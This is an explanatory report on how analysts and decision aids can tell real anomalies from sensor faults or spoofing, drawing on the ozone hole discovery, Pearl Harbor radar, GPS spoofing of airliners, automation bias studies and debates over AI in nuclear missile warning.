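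Observers at Halley, a British station in Antarctica, had been measuring ozone from the ground since 1956. Jonathan Shanklin, a physicist in Cambridge, worked through a backlog of their handwritten readings and found that springtime ozone had been falling since the late 1970s. By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by UKRI, Britain's research funding agency.

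Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the finding in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They noted that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so a shift in air movements was an unlikely cause of the ozone loss. They suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic air especially sensitive to chlorine.

#### What the satellite measured

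NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since 1978. Its software estimated the amount of ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The totals in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 units. The software could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged anything below 180 units as possibly wrong.

The team was about nine months behind in its processing and reached the data for October 1983 only in June 1984. In that data, the number of readings flagged as too low rose suddenly. The satellite was well past its one-year design life, so the team first suspected a malfunction but soon ruled it out.

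Next, the team looked for a ground measurement to compare with the satellite data. The archive had data from an American station at the South Pole, which reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The team had good reason to trust this station, but its readings were wrong because its staff had used the wrong wavelengths. Data from Halley would have supported the satellite readings, but the archive did not include them.

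In October 1984, the South Pole station sent new data directly to NASA that agreed with the satellite's. In December, the team submitted a summary of its results for a conference in Prague the following August. By the time they showed their map of the ozone hole there, the British paper had already been published.

Better communication might have brought the two groups together sooner. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre asking whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 units at Halley. The centre forwarded the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that it reached the satellite team, which had not yet processed the data anyway. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, reported low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, but few people noticed.

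#### Did NASA's software discard the data?

In the popular version of this story, NASA's computers discarded the low readings and nobody knew until the British paper appeared. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, still tells students that the scientists instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

McPeters rejected this account in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). The software flagged questionable data but never threw any away. McPeters blamed the myth on a NASA colleague who had not directly worked on processing the ozone data and gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

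Farman accepted that NASA had kept the data but was still critical. In an interview quoted in the comments on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017), he said the software had flagged about 70% of the October readings but "no-one was looking at it".

The evidence favours NASA on this point. The summary for the Prague conference, which dates from five months before the British paper, reported "anomalously small ozone densities". Farman also thought that NASA knew by about January 1985. As Gavin Schmidt concludes, the delay had more to do with poor communication between researchers than with blind faith in software.

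Farman was right that a flag is useful only if somebody follows it up. The team did so in 1984, but an earlier cluster of flags went unexplained. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting where the software had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. One kind of failure occurred when an ozone value was below a limit, which Kleespies believes was 200 units. Most failures of this kind were over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without reaching a conclusion.

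Kleespies regards those failures as an early sign of ozone destruction. This is doubtful, because the British Antarctic Survey dates the first signs at Halley to 1976. But the failures do raise a question about the later limit of 180 units. McPeters called that limit reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983. If earlier checks had already marked very low readings as unreliable, his argument was partly circular.

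In Bayes' rule, rejecting every reading below a fixed limit is like setting the prior odds that such readings are real to zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could change the conclusion. Flagging the readings instead avoids this, provided that somebody checks them.

### The radar sighting before Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at the Opana radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* puts the first detection at 7:02 a.m., when the aircraft were 137 miles away. According to *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks article on nuclear warning, one of the soldiers tested the equipment for faults and found none.

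They reported the sighting to Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who told them not to worry about it. The aircraft were Japanese, and the attack began at about 7:50.

Tyler mistook the radar contact for a harmless flight of American B-17 bombers; he did not think the radar was broken. The National Park Service describes the flight as scheduled, but according to the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*, from an official inquiry, Tyler did not know that any bombers were coming and suspected it only after hearing a radio station on his way to work. He had seen the plotting board in operation only once before, so he had little basis for judging what was normal.

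### Which evidence separates the explanations?

The most useful evidence is whatever the four explanations predict differently:

| Evidence | Real event | Natural look-alike | Fault | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor that uses a different physical effect | Usually agrees | Usually disagrees | Usually disagrees | Agrees if the attacker can reach it |
| How the signal develops | As the event would | Follows its natural cause, such as the season or the Sun's position | May be constant, drifting or random | As the attacker chooses |
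| Where it appears | Around the event | Wherever the natural cause operates | Wherever the faulty equipment is in use | Wherever the attacker can reach |
| Instrument tests | Pass | Pass | Often fail | Often pass |

Sensors that measure different physical effects can help tell a real event from bad data. In the American system for detecting nuclear explosions, an infrared sensor follows a missile, and other sensors look for the right mix of light, radio pulse and radiation at the end of its path. Few accidents could imitate all of these signals. But requiring the sensors to agree also means missing more real events, as War on the Rocks warns. If three independent sensors each detect 95% of explosions, all three will detect the same one only 86% of the time.

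Time can reveal a pattern that a fault would be unlikely to produce. In September and October 1956, the first ozone readings from Halley were about 150 units lower than expected, and scientists suspected a mistake or a faulty instrument. The readings rose to the expected level in November. When the same pattern appeared a year later, the scientists realised that it was real. Low readings that merely persisted would have proved little, since a faulty instrument can also keep reading low. According to the British Antarctic Survey, a ring of winds around the South Pole was keeping ozone low until late spring. This was a natural seasonal effect, separate from the later damage by CFCs.

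In October 1983, the satellite's readings were abnormal over Antarctica but normal elsewhere. A general instrument fault would probably have affected other regions too. But a fault could have appeared only under Antarctic conditions, such as low sunlight, so the team still needed a measurement from the ground.

**Instrument health.** A failed test is strong evidence of a fault, but a passed test does not prove that a reading is true. At Opana, a passed test correctly ruled out a broken radar but did not show whose aircraft the radar had detected. A sensor's long record of good service can make an uncommon reading more credible. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) considers many reports of ordinary events followed by one report of an uncommon event. As the ordinary reports accumulate, the probability of the uncommon event falls towards zero if the calculation ignores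 what the reports reveal about reliability, but approaches 50% if it includes this. The long record suggests that both uncommon events and false reports are rare. This reasoning does not apply if the sensor has since broken or somebody has begun to spoof it.

Analysts can test whether a known cause explains an unusual reading by looking for the other effects it would have. Shanklin wondered whether a volcanic eruption in 1982 had lowered the ozone readings, but the decline had begun years earlier. He could also rule out the solar cycle, the Sun's regular rise and fall in activity, because the record from Halley station covered more than one cycle. The satellite researchers could not, because they used data only from 1976 onwards, which was too short a period.

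If someone would gain from faking an event, deception is more probable even before anyone examines the data. It may not be more probable relative to a real attack, though, because a hostile government could have reasons for both. Deception can also hide a real event. War on the Rocks suggests that an enemy might persuade operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite, or cause false alarms in advance so that they distrust a real one.

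Multiplying the likelihood ratios from all these kinds of evidence is valid only if the kinds of evidence are independent under each explanation. Five sensor tests that all depend on the same clock may provide little more evidence than one.

### Methods that try to name the cause

Several recent methods try to determine the cause of an anomaly as well as detect it. They are better at separating faults from attacks than at recognising real events.

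#### Following a value through the system

Ahsan and colleagues compare the same measurement at three points in the control system for equipment such as solar panels and batteries: the measuring device, the network message and the application's log. They also follow it through the program's calculations. An analyst then applies rules that work roughly as follows:

1. If the value is abnormal but the same at all three points, and the calculations are correct, the cause is probably a fault.
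2. If the value in the message differs from the value at the device, somebody has probably altered it on the way.
3. If all three values agree but a later calculation gives an unexpected result, somebody has probably tampered with the program's memory.

In one case, the device recorded 1,156,740 but the message contained 1,430,308, so the analyst correctly identified an attack. In another, a real fault produced a reading of 1,972,302, and an attacker changed it to 1,896,739 in the message. The analyst found the attack but missed the fault, because the rules were designed to find a single cause.

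The five case studies used invented event records, so they show how the method works but not how often it is right. Under the first rule, the method would also label a correct report of an unprecedented power surge as a fault, because the report would be abnormal and the same at all three points. A sensor deceived at the point of measurement would get the same label.

#### Checking both ends of a control loop

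*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses two detectors. One beside the controller checks whether the measurements are what the controller's commands should produce. The other, beside the equipment, checks whether the commands are what the equipment's measurements should produce.

Suppose a controller keeps a tank at 20 degrees by ordering 2 kilowatts of heat for every degree below that. The tank is at 18 degrees, so the controller orders 4 kilowatts. An attacker changes the order to 10 kilowatts and sends the controller the temperatures that 4 kilowatts would have produced. A detector beside the controller finds nothing wrong, but one beside the tank receives an order for 10 kilowatts when the temperature requires only 4.

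If the heater breaks instead, the detector beside the controller detects that the tank is not warming up. The detector beside the tank raises no alarm, because the orders still match the temperature. Comparing the two detectors' outputs therefore distinguishes the fault from the attack.

Xue and colleagues prove that their method can make this distinction in a linear system, and they support the proof with simulations. However, an exceptionally cold flood around the tank would produce the same pattern as a broken heater. Holding ice against the thermometer would too, because both detectors would receive the same false temperature. The method identifies only one kind of deception, tampering with the messages between the controller and the equipment.

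#### Estimating which sensors are compromised

To keep their calculation manageable, Andersson and Dán treat attacks on different sensors as independent. Under this assumption, if two sensors each have a 1% chance of being compromised, there is a 0.01% chance that both are. But if a spoofer who reaches one always reaches the other, the true figure is 1%, a hundred times as high. The method may underestimate the probability of a coordinated attack at first, although further alerts can correct this.

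None of these methods has a category for a real but unprecedented event, and neither does the oilfield classifier that Aljumaily and colleagues tested. This is hard to fix with more training data because nobody has examples of an event that has never happened. A high out-of-distribution score does not identify such an event either, since it shows only that the input is unfamiliar.

A physical theory can help, because it predicts what else should happen if the event is real. Scientists could test the proposed chemical explanation for the ozone hole, and aircraft measurements in 1987 provided definitive evidence for it, according to Gavin Schmidt. A decision aid could make similar predictions if its designers gave it a good model of the physics, but the model might be wrong under conditions that nobody has observed.

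### When the available data cannot decide

An analyst cannot use the data alone to choose between two explanations that predict it equally well, such as a real event and a perfect imitation by a spoofer who controls every sensor.

The answer can also depend too heavily on the starting odds, which are usually guesses for events that have never happened. In the example with a second independent sensor, starting odds of 1 to 10,000 gave a probability of 8.7%. Starting odds of 1 to 1,000 would have given 49%, and 1 to 100,000 would have given 0.9%. When experts disagree this much about how rare an event is, a single figure is misleading. Reporting a range is more honest and shows whether the disagreement matters for the decision.

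Sometimes the data that would show whether a reading is real arrives too late. In the summer of 1984, NASA's team had a satellite ozone reading below 180 Dobson units and a ground reading of about 300, and could not yet tell which was wrong. The team could wait for another Antarctic spring, but Petrov had to judge the Soviet missile warning of 1983 before radar could confirm or contradict it.

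## What should a decision aid and its operators do with doubtful input?

A decision aid sometimes has to handle a reading before anyone can tell whether it is true. An airliner, for example, travels about 250 metres every second while its crew work out where they are.

### Six possible responses

| Response | When it works | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the source | Enough good sources remain | The excluded source is the correct one, or another system still uses the bad data |
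| Hold the last good value | The quantity changes slowly and the doubt is brief | The value goes out of date, or the system accepts a bad one when the hold ends |
| Widen the stated uncertainty | Whoever uses the result takes the uncertainty into account | The next program or person looks only at the central value |
| Seek another measurement | There is time, and the new source has different weaknesses | One cause affects both sources, or the answer arrives too late |
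| Abstain | A person or another system can take over | People take silence to mean safety, or an attacker wants the aid out of action |
| Pass the data on with a warning | The recipient has the time and means to check | Warnings are so common that people ignore them |

Excluding a source protects only the systems that stop using it. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), to which 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and others contributed, explains that deselecting GPS in the navigation computer does not turn off the receiver or protect the terrain warning system, which gets the satellite position directly. Many pilots mistakenly believe that it does both.

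A held value needs a time limit and a safe rule for what happens when the limit expires. The computers on Qantas flight 72 lacked a safe rule. Some quantities go out of date faster than others. An airliner's last known position is wrong by 2.5 kilometres after ten seconds, but its last known heading may be usable for much longer. *Recognising, mitigating and adapting to GNSS interference (jamming or spoofing)*, guidance from the Australian regulator CASA, advises pilots to base their first headings on the last reliable navigation information and then change to another source.

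Airbus's flight-test equipment widens the stated uncertainty when satellite and inertial data disagree. In the earlier example, a spoofer moves the satellite position 5,000 metres east, and the inertial position has a typical error of 1,000 metres. The satellite position gets almost all the weight at its normal stated error of 10 metres. If the system raises the stated error to 5,000 metres, the weight drops to 4%, and the fused position moves only about 190 metres.

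But the satellite position might be right and the inertial one wrong. The fused position would then be about 4,800 metres off, while the usual formula would put its typical error at only 980 metres. A system that does not know which source is bad should report a range that covers both positions. That range may be too wide for a landing, but it would still show whether the aircraft was clear of the mountains.

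Systems also need a rule for when to trust a source again. OPSGROUP suggests waiting for about ten minutes of normal GPS readings after leaving a spoofed area. Even then, in most cases only a hard reset guarantees that the receiver holds no false data.

### How time and reversibility change the choice

The probability at which it makes sense to act on a warning depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, M the harm from ignoring a true warning and F the harm from acting on a false one. Acting does less expected harm if

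p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F/(F + M).

Suppose ignoring a true terrain warning is 10,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary climb. The crew should then climb if there is even a 0.01% chance that the warning is true. If acting on a false warning is instead 1,000 times as harmful as ignoring a true one, as might be the case for launching nuclear missiles, operators should act only if the warning is at least 99.9% likely to be true.

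M should include only the harm that acting now would prevent. If a country could still retaliate after an attack, it loses less by waiting, so it should demand stronger evidence before launching.

Waiting for another measurement makes sense if it could change the decision and will arrive in time to act on. A reversible step can give operators more time. In June 1980 the Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines, which it could shut down again, while officers checked the warning. CASA advises pilots who are unsure of their position and below the minimum safe altitude to climb above all the terrain in the area.

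### False terrain warnings in airliners

A modern terrain warning system has a predictive mode that uses the aircraft's position from satellite navigation to look for high ground ahead. It also has basic modes that use a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. According to OPSGROUP, spoofing does not affect the basic modes.

A false position or altitude can trigger a false "Pull up" warning from the predictive mode when the aircraft is at cruising altitude. No terrain on Earth rises above about 29,000 feet, so above that height a comparison with the barometric altimeter, which measures air pressure, could in principle show that the warning is false. In many of the cases OPSGROUP collected, the warnings continued from cruise until landing, and the crew could not silence them.

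The US regulator, the FAA, warned airlines in January 2024 in *SAFO 24002* that interference could trigger unreliable terrain warnings. Its briefing from the same year, *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, describes the pilots' dilemma of whether to ignore the warning or fly the mandatory escape manoeuvre.

#### How crews responded

One air traffic control centre told OPSGROUP that it received 2,021 reports of GPS interference between January and July 2024. The reports included 36 terrain warnings and 8 climbs without clearance, all of which the centre attributed to spoofing. The true numbers are probably higher because crews do not report every event.

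An unexpected climb can bring an aircraft close to others above it. The collision avoidance system offers less protection then, because terrain warnings take priority over its instructions. A climb at cruising altitude can also slow the aircraft towards a stall, and some crews reported that their speed dropped rapidly.

OPSGROUP found that false alerts had become so common that other crews were doubting warnings and reacting late. About 70% of the nearly 2,000 flight crew members who answered its survey rated their concern about safety as very high or extreme. People worried about spoofing were probably more likely to answer, so this figure may overstate concern among pilots in general.

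IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) identifies flight into terrain and mid-air collision as the two main risk areas. Ignoring a true warning can lead to flight into terrain, and obeying a false one can lead to a mid-air collision.

#### Ten minutes near Bacău

On the night of 1 December 2025, a Dan Air Airbus A319 from London was descending towards Bacău in Romania. Deșteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău*, a regional news report, gives the airline's timeline. At 23:45, controllers told the crew that radar showed the aircraft about 3.5 nautical miles from the position on its instruments. The instruments still looked normal, and the crew did not immediately recognise the problem. Ten minutes later, the terrain warning sounded. The crew abandoned the approach, climbed to about 11,000 feet and landed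 safely on the second attempt, with controllers guiding them by radar.

According to the French accident investigator BEA's notice *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, the aircraft was about four nautical miles to the right of the approach path while its navigation system still indicated high accuracy. The notice is based on preliminary Romanian data.

The crew had an independent measurement ten minutes before the alarm, but they trusted a convincing display over it. Dan Air blamed spoofing, and listed fatigue, workload, trust in GPS and confirmation bias among the contributing factors. The notice includes the phrase "proximity to ground", so the terrain warning may well have been genuine. A crew that had learned to dismiss such warnings might have continued the approach.

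#### What guidance followed

OPSGROUP advises crews to prepare about 45 minutes before they expect spoofing. They should deselect GPS in the navigation computer, set the aircraft clock to run independently and switch off the predictive terrain mode at cruising altitude if their airline has approved it. They should always obey the basic warnings immediately. Airbus organises its procedure similarly, with separate steps for before, within and after the interference area.

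It makes sense to treat the two kinds of warning differently, because the crew then respond according to which measurement could be false. But with the predictive mode off, the crew may get little warning of a steep slope ahead, because the radio altimeter measures only the ground below. The hardest case is a predictive warning during an approach in cloud, when the mountain could be real and there is little time to check. OPSGROUP asks crews to agree beforehand how they will respond to each type of alert.

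According to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which quotes Aviation Week, the European regulator EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach.

In February 2026, EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* included an action to harmonise how airlines and controllers deal with false terrain warnings. Airlines and controllers still had no common procedure more than a year after OPSGROUP's report. The plan also proposes studying portable spoofing detectors and a map of interference, similar to a weather map, on pilots' tablets. It rules out separate technical fixes for every aircraft type in the short term.

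EASA updated its advice in July 2026 in *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*. It warns that no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing, and advises crews to compare the satellite position and time with other sources. It also asks manufacturers to assess what happens when interference affects several systems at once. None of this is mandatory, because EASA does not currently consider the problem an "unsafe condition" that would justify an order.

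The FAA's guide for pilots also lists effects on people, including mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts. RNT Foundation reproduces the list. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that a March 2026 update added more detail on recognising false terrain warnings.

### What frequent false alarms do to people

Experiments support the pilots' worry, but the effect is not inevitable. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, some of them false. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to nearly all or nearly none.

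Matching the response rate to the alarm's reliability is usually a poor strategy. If 25% of alarms are true and a person answers 25% of all alarms at random, they will miss three-quarters of the real events and still answer many false alarms. Without other evidence to tell the alarms apart, it is better to answer all of them or none, depending on whether missing a real event or answering a false alarm does more harm.

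Results from real workplaces can be more encouraging. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied alerts that warn controllers when two aircraft may come too close. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted more slowly. Controllers often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded.

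The controllers could see the aircraft on radar and judge the danger for themselves. A pilot in cloud has much less information for judging whether a terrain warning is real. This suggests that people can cope with many false alarms if they have good independent information, and that an aid should show the evidence behind its warnings.

### What wrong advice does to people

People can also trust an aid too much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students fly a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid tended to miss events it didn't report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted them. Students without the aid did better at monitoring.

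Experts make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
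|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore weak protection against corrupted input, especially if the person sees the aid's advice before forming a judgement.

Researchers have published few tests of language-model decision aids on corrupted or conflicting data so far, and most use text instead of live sensor readings. In one of the more relevant tests, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) gave six language models 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a disease or laboratory test that does not exist. Depending on the model and the prompt, the models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt designed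 to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%.

Those models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, so the percentages may no longer apply. The test also did not measure whether doctors would have noticed the errors. But it showed that a model can turn one false input into a fluent explanation, which may be harder to doubt than the random numbers on the American displays in 1980.

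### Would AI make missile warning safer?

Military planners face the same choices about doubtful input, with less time and far worse consequences. They disagree about whether AI would help.

#### The case for better fusion

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect the United States to use AI to combine data from different sensors, which they think would reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. They base this on official documents and statements. The head of US Strategic Command called AI "central" to modernising nuclear command systems in 2025, but said humans would have final authority over the use of nuclear weapons.

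Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also sees a possible benefit. AI can analyse data faster and more comprehensively than people, so it could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate.

These expectations are reasonable because combining independent measurements reduces random errors. But neither source reports a test of such a system, and outsiders cannot see the results of any secret tests.

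#### The case against a single verdict

A fused score can hide a disagreement between sensors. Suppose an infrared satellite's data multiplies the odds of an attack by 10,000, but a radar that should have detected the missiles by now shows nothing, which divides the odds by 20. Together they multiply the odds by 500. Two sensors that each multiplied the odds by about 22 would produce almost the same score, but those sensors would agree, whereas either the satellite or the radar is probably wrong. An officer who sees only the score cannot tell these situations apart.

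In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) imagine an operator in 2028 who has less than two minutes to assess a warning and can no longer see the raw data. They expect people to overestimate an AI system's accuracy because it will correctly report "no attack" day after day. A program that always reported "no attack" would have the same record.

Training data is another problem. Developers have few missile launches to train models on, so they would rely on simulations, which depend on possibly mistaken intelligence about enemy weapons. Falcone and colleagues warn that a model trained on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Messmer adds that peacetime data may be a poor guide to a crisis.

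Human supervisors do not reliably catch such mistakes either. Messmer points out that the American Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved.

#### Technical safeguards in China

China now has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Richter and Tom (2026) judge in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that it probably does not require this. They find that Chinese experts mostly propose technical remedies for false alarms and seldom discuss political or procedural ones that might slow the response.

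Chinese researchers have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. One group proposed combining several radar scans before declaring a detection. Others want to use AI to merge data from many sensors into one assessment. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections.

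This evidence is indirect because engineers write about engineering, and China's rules for using nuclear weapons are secret. Richter and Tom acknowledge that no outsider can be highly confident about those rules. They suggest looking for signs that China keeps the checks separate, such as "dual algorithms" that each assess one type of sensor.

AI could process each sensor's data separately, and the display could show both assessments beside the fused one. This would remove much of the conflict between the two sides. The algorithms would also need different training data and software, or the same mistake could affect both.

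#### Authenticating the data and gaining time

Falcone and colleagues worry that an attacker could inject false data into the warning system to hide real missiles or show fake ones. Signing each sensor's data would protect against this better than the checks NORAD added in 1980. But a signature would not help if a sensor mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles, or if someone tampered with software before the sensor signed its data.

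Falcone and colleagues also support "decide under attack", a proposal by a retired admiral, James Winnefeld, that would let the president order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning turned out to be false. The United States now keeps the option to launch while enemy missiles are on their way, which leaves about 25 minutes to detect an attack, assess it, inform the president and decide. They argue that enough American missiles would survive a first strike to make the delay possible.

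The proposal has the advantage of making the first decision reversible, but only while the president can still communicate with the forces. If an attacker faked a warning and then cut communications, the strike might go ahead because nobody could cancel it. Falcone and colleagues recognise this danger but expect other means of communication to still work if no real attack had happened. A safer version would require a new order to launch after evidence of an attack had arrived, but that order might not get through if the attack were real.

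Faster warning does not guarantee longer deliberation. The June 1980 alert continued long after NORAD reported that its sensors were clear. If AI saves five minutes, leaders gain time to think only if their procedures do not also schedule the decision five minutes earlier.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. The Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

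Providers must also protect systems against people who try to exploit the systems' weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Article 15 does not set a maximum error rate or specify what a system should do with doubtful input. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.

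The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, such as safety components used to manage electricity supply, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 15 does not directly cover the two main cases here. The Act leaves the details for civil aviation to aviation law, whose future rules must take these requirements into account. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, including missile warning.
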